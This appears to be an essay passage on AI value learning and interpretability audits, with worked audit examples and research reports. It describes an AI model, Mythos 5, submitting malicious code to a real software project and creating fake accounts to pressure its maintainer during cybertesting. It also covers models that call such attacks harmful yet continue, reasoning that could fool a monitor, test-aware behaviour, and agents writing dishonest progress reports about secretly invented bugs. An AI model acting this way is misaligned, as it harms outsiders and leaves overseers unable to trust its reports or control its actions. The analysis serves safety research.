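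### Values that depend on things people do not observe

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes a difficulty that remains even when the learner understands people well. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. A genocide is taking place in one of them, but the pictures don't draw attention to it. The person ranks the worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide if they knew about it.

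People's values concern what they believe is in the world, including many things they infer rather than observe and some they never think to infer. Value learning therefore needs a way to direct a system's goals at the right hidden quantity. Ratings most directly reflect what raters notice, and the system's own model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to the hidden quantity.

Raters often can't tell whether someone consented. A rater who reads a transcript of a consultation sees the patient agree, but may not see that her brother threatened her beforehand. Suppose the model has one feature for consent and another for consultations that look consensual. The second predicts ratings better, so training on ratings may teach the model to pursue the appearance of consent. Finding an accurate concept of consent in a model therefore doesn't show that training taught the model to pursue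 consent.

de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, raises a related problem about sample size. People care about far more than they can show through their actions, so a system has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. Many predictions can fit that sample, which is why a tester needs cases that separate them.

### An audit of consent

Suppose a tester finds a feature in the hospital's assistant and wants to know whether it represents consent or only that the patient said yes. The tester chooses 20 inferences from the written-out role of consent and records what each reading predicts. Some tests describe a case and check whether the feature is active. Others change the feature's activation and check whether the model changes its verdict on the operation. The numbers in this example are invented.

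The readings agree on 17 of the inferences. Both predict, for example, that the feature will be inactive when a patient refuses. They disagree on three:

| Case | If the feature represents consent | If it represents "said yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A patient agrees because a relative threatens her | Inactive | Active |
| A patient agrees after the surgeon lies about a risk | Inactive | Active |
| A patient agrees, then changes her mind | Becomes inactive | Stays active |

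Suppose each test has a 10 per cent error rate, so that a result matches the correct reading's prediction nine times in ten. If the feature is inactive in the case of the threat, that result had a probability of 0.9 on the consent reading and 0.1 on the other, which favours consent by 9 to 1. If all three results favour consent and the errors are independent, the combined ratio is

$$9 \times 9 \times 9 = 729$$

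A tester who had considered both readings equally likely should now favour consent by 729 to 1. One who had thought "said yes" ten times as likely as consent should now favour consent by about 73 to 1. If one of the three results had supported "said yes" instead, the first tester's odds would have been only 9 × 9 ÷ 9, or 9 to 1.

The other 17 tests do not distinguish the two concepts, so the total score can be misleading. A feature for consent would match the consent predictions in 18 of the 20 tests on average, and a feature for "said yes" would match them in 15.6. But the probability of scoring exactly 17 is about 19 per cent for a consent feature and 21 per cent for a "said yes" feature. A developer who reports only that the model passed 17 of the 20 tests has therefore given almost no evidence about which concept the model has.

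The figure of 729 also depends on the errors being independent. If the feature responds to distress, and the tester made the patient sound distressed in all three stories, the three results may provide little more evidence than a single test. The tester could reduce this risk by writing several versions of each story, including some with a cheerful patient.

The ratio stays at 1 to 1 against a rival that agrees with consent on all 20 inferences, which might be "said yes and has not complained". Suppose that in the tester's stories the threatened patient tells a nurse, the deceived patient discovers the lie and protests, and the third patient objects to going ahead. Consent and the absence of complaints then always go together. The tester could separate them with a patient who never discovers the surgeon's lie and so does not complain. If the feature were inactive in that story, the result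 would favour consent by 9 to 1.

Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus" implies that any finite list of test results will fit some rival interpretation of a concept, but testers don't have to treat all rivals as equally likely. A hospital's feedback data would probably include complaints, so training could easily have produced a concept that depends on them, but nothing in training is likely to have produced "consent, except on Tuesdays". Training records can help a tester decide which rival to test next.

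### A model that recognises harm and attacks anyway

Passing this audit would not show that the assistant acts on consent, because a model's conduct can differ from its answers, as an incident in July 2026 illustrates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

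Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, of the kind models use to keep track of long tasks, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

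After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was outside the scope of the test. With 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting those in which it only prepared further steps. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 trials.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

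These results are good evidence that a model can classify an act as harmful without that judgement controlling what it does. They don't show where the connection between judgement and action fails. The model may recognise the harm during the task and go ahead regardless, or it may persuade itself that nobody real is involved. Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as evidence that he was simulated, although many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the invalid arguments they catalogued supported this conclusion. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably to complete the task.

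Models may also fail to consider harm. Depending on the model, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the trials in which they attacked. The study relied on this reasoning and on the models' answers, which may not reflect what happened inside them. A tester with access to activations could check whether a harm feature is active while the model prepares the attack. If it is, the model's judgement about harm is probably not affecting its choice. If it isn't, increasing the feature's activation could show whether the model would stop once it represented the harm.

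Restraint is also hard to interpret. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of trials. When it held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as not being able to create an account. The newer Mythos 5.1 tried in only 0.3 per cent of trials, and its reasoning was mostly about scope or harm. But newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

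### Training a model to voice principles

What a model would say about its conduct may not govern that conduct, but training might strengthen the connection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one such attempt, called counterfactual reflection training. The researchers collected 10,000 partly finished tasks from Claude Haiku 4.5, stopped each at a random turn, and added a request to reflect, such as a question about the most honest thing to do next. They trained the model to answer by applying principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its models should behave. They trained it only on these answers and did not ask it to reflect in the later tests.

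One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. The model had to continue each transcript by writing a progress report. The other test used 100 scenarios in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive, for example by exaggerating legal risks to increase a firm's fees. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more dishonesty.

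The researchers then looked for words about ethics and reflection, such as "ethical" and "truth", that had become more prominent in the model's internal states after training. They removed the matching directions from the model's activations, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, directions removed | After training, directions removed |
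|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden orders | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the test with invented bugs, removing the directions reversed 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement and had no effect on the untrained model. This is strong evidence that training improved the reports largely through these representations.

Most of the improvement in the test for hidden orders seems to depend on something other than the directions. Removing them raised the trained model's score by 0.18, a little over half of the original improvement, but it also raised the untrained model's score by 0.10. After the removal, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the untrained one, compared with 0.33 lower before.

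Both tests measured what the model told people, so they don't show that the training would stop a model from attacking a stranger's software project. They also don't show which concept the directions represent. The model learned to produce the reflections of a well-behaved assistant, so the directions might represent honesty or only the way such an assistant talks about it. A tester could check whether strengthening the directions produces more reports that praise transparency at length but leave out the invented bug. If it did, the second reading would be more plausible.

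### Extending a concept to new cases

A hospital's AI assistant will eventually meet cases that no audit included. Suppose it can predict that a frightened patient will agree to an operation if it mentions the survival rate first, and refuse if it mentions the death rate first. Both rates are accurate. People have had little reason to decide whether agreement obtained this way is freely given, because no doctor could predict patients so accurately.

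In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that much of philosophy consists of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers compare their intuitions about cases with general principles and revise both until they fit. There may be no objectively correct way to do this for ethical concepts, but people may still want AI systems to extend those concepts in ways those people would endorse on reflection. A system would need both the ability and the disposition to reason this way. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to acquire the ability eventually and considers the disposition the main challenge. The replayed attack is a simpler example of the gap between ability and disposition, since Mythos 5 could give the right answer but did not act on it.

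A system can't always ask people what to do. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation, where a highly capable system may face choices that people can't understand or don't have time to consider. Asking may also raise the problem of manipulation, if the system can predict that one wording will get a yes and another a no.

The best available test is probably to leave whole categories of cases out of training. A tester could exclude every case in which someone predicts a patient's reactions, then compare the model's verdicts on such cases with the verdicts people reach after long discussion. This would be more informative than another hundred cases about threats. But people may still disagree after discussion, so the tester has to decide whose verdicts to use as the standard. Carlsmith points out that ethics also lacks the empirical feedback available in other fields. No later measurement will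 show that a patient's agreement was free, the way a blood test can eventually show that a dose was harmful.

An unexpected verdict may not show that the model has a different concept either. The model could have started with the human concept and extended it by a different method, and Carlsmith notes that the line between starting point and method is often unclear even for two human philosophers. There are no human verdicts to compare with the model's on cases people can't understand, so confidence about those cases has to come from how the model reasons about cases people can judge.

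### Whether prediction and control are enough

Someone might object that testers don't need to know what a model's concepts mean. If they can predict what the model will do, and change its behaviour when they dislike the prediction, it may not matter whether a feature really represents honesty. On this deflationary view, talk of meaning is at most a convenient way to describe behaviour.

Carlsmith's essay partly supports this. He imagines an AI with a somewhat inhuman concept of honesty, "schmonesty", that overlaps heavily with ours. It might be honest enough in the cases that matter, even if the two concepts diverged in others. He adds that a concept has to withstand only the pressure the system puts on it. A system that treats honesty as a limit on how it pursues other goals is less likely to seek out strange borderline cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. People don't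 need a subtle theory to recognise that killing everyone, or lying about one's motives, is unacceptable.

The deflationary view is right about differences that could never affect behaviour. Putnam's shifted reading, on which "arsenic" refers to bleach, does not change any warning a model gives, so a hospital can ignore it.

Harm and disapproval are different concepts because they lead to different behaviour, though the difference may appear only after deployment. Suppose the two readings give different answers to one medical question in 1,000. A test of 500 randomly chosen questions has a 61 per cent chance of including none of these. If the model then answers a million questions, about 1,000 of its answers will depend on which reading is correct. If the test included none of the questions on which the readings differ, its results fit both, and the tester can't predict those 1,000 answers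 without another reason to prefer one reading.

A deflationist could avoid the word "meaning" and call the readings hypotheses about how the model generalises. This would lose nothing of practical value, but the tester would still have to distinguish the hypotheses, using the same evidence: cases where they diverge, interventions, and records of what training rewarded. Even including such cases in the test might not help if ordinary raters mark the answers, because a model that follows the raters' approval would then get the higher score.

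Control could make up for poor prediction if developers noticed mistakes in time to correct them. If the model recommended a dose that caused seizures within an hour, they would probably hear about it, but they might never connect its advice with kidney damage ten years later. Monitoring can also fail. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of another Mythos 5 incident, in which an automated monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning made it look justified.

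Manipulation is even harder to correct afterwards, because the people who would have to notice it are the ones whose judgement the system has influenced. Carlsmith thinks developers can postpone many difficult philosophical questions until they have safe AI systems to help with them. He worries that developers can't postpone questions about manipulation, because the systems that help will be able to manipulate the people they work with.
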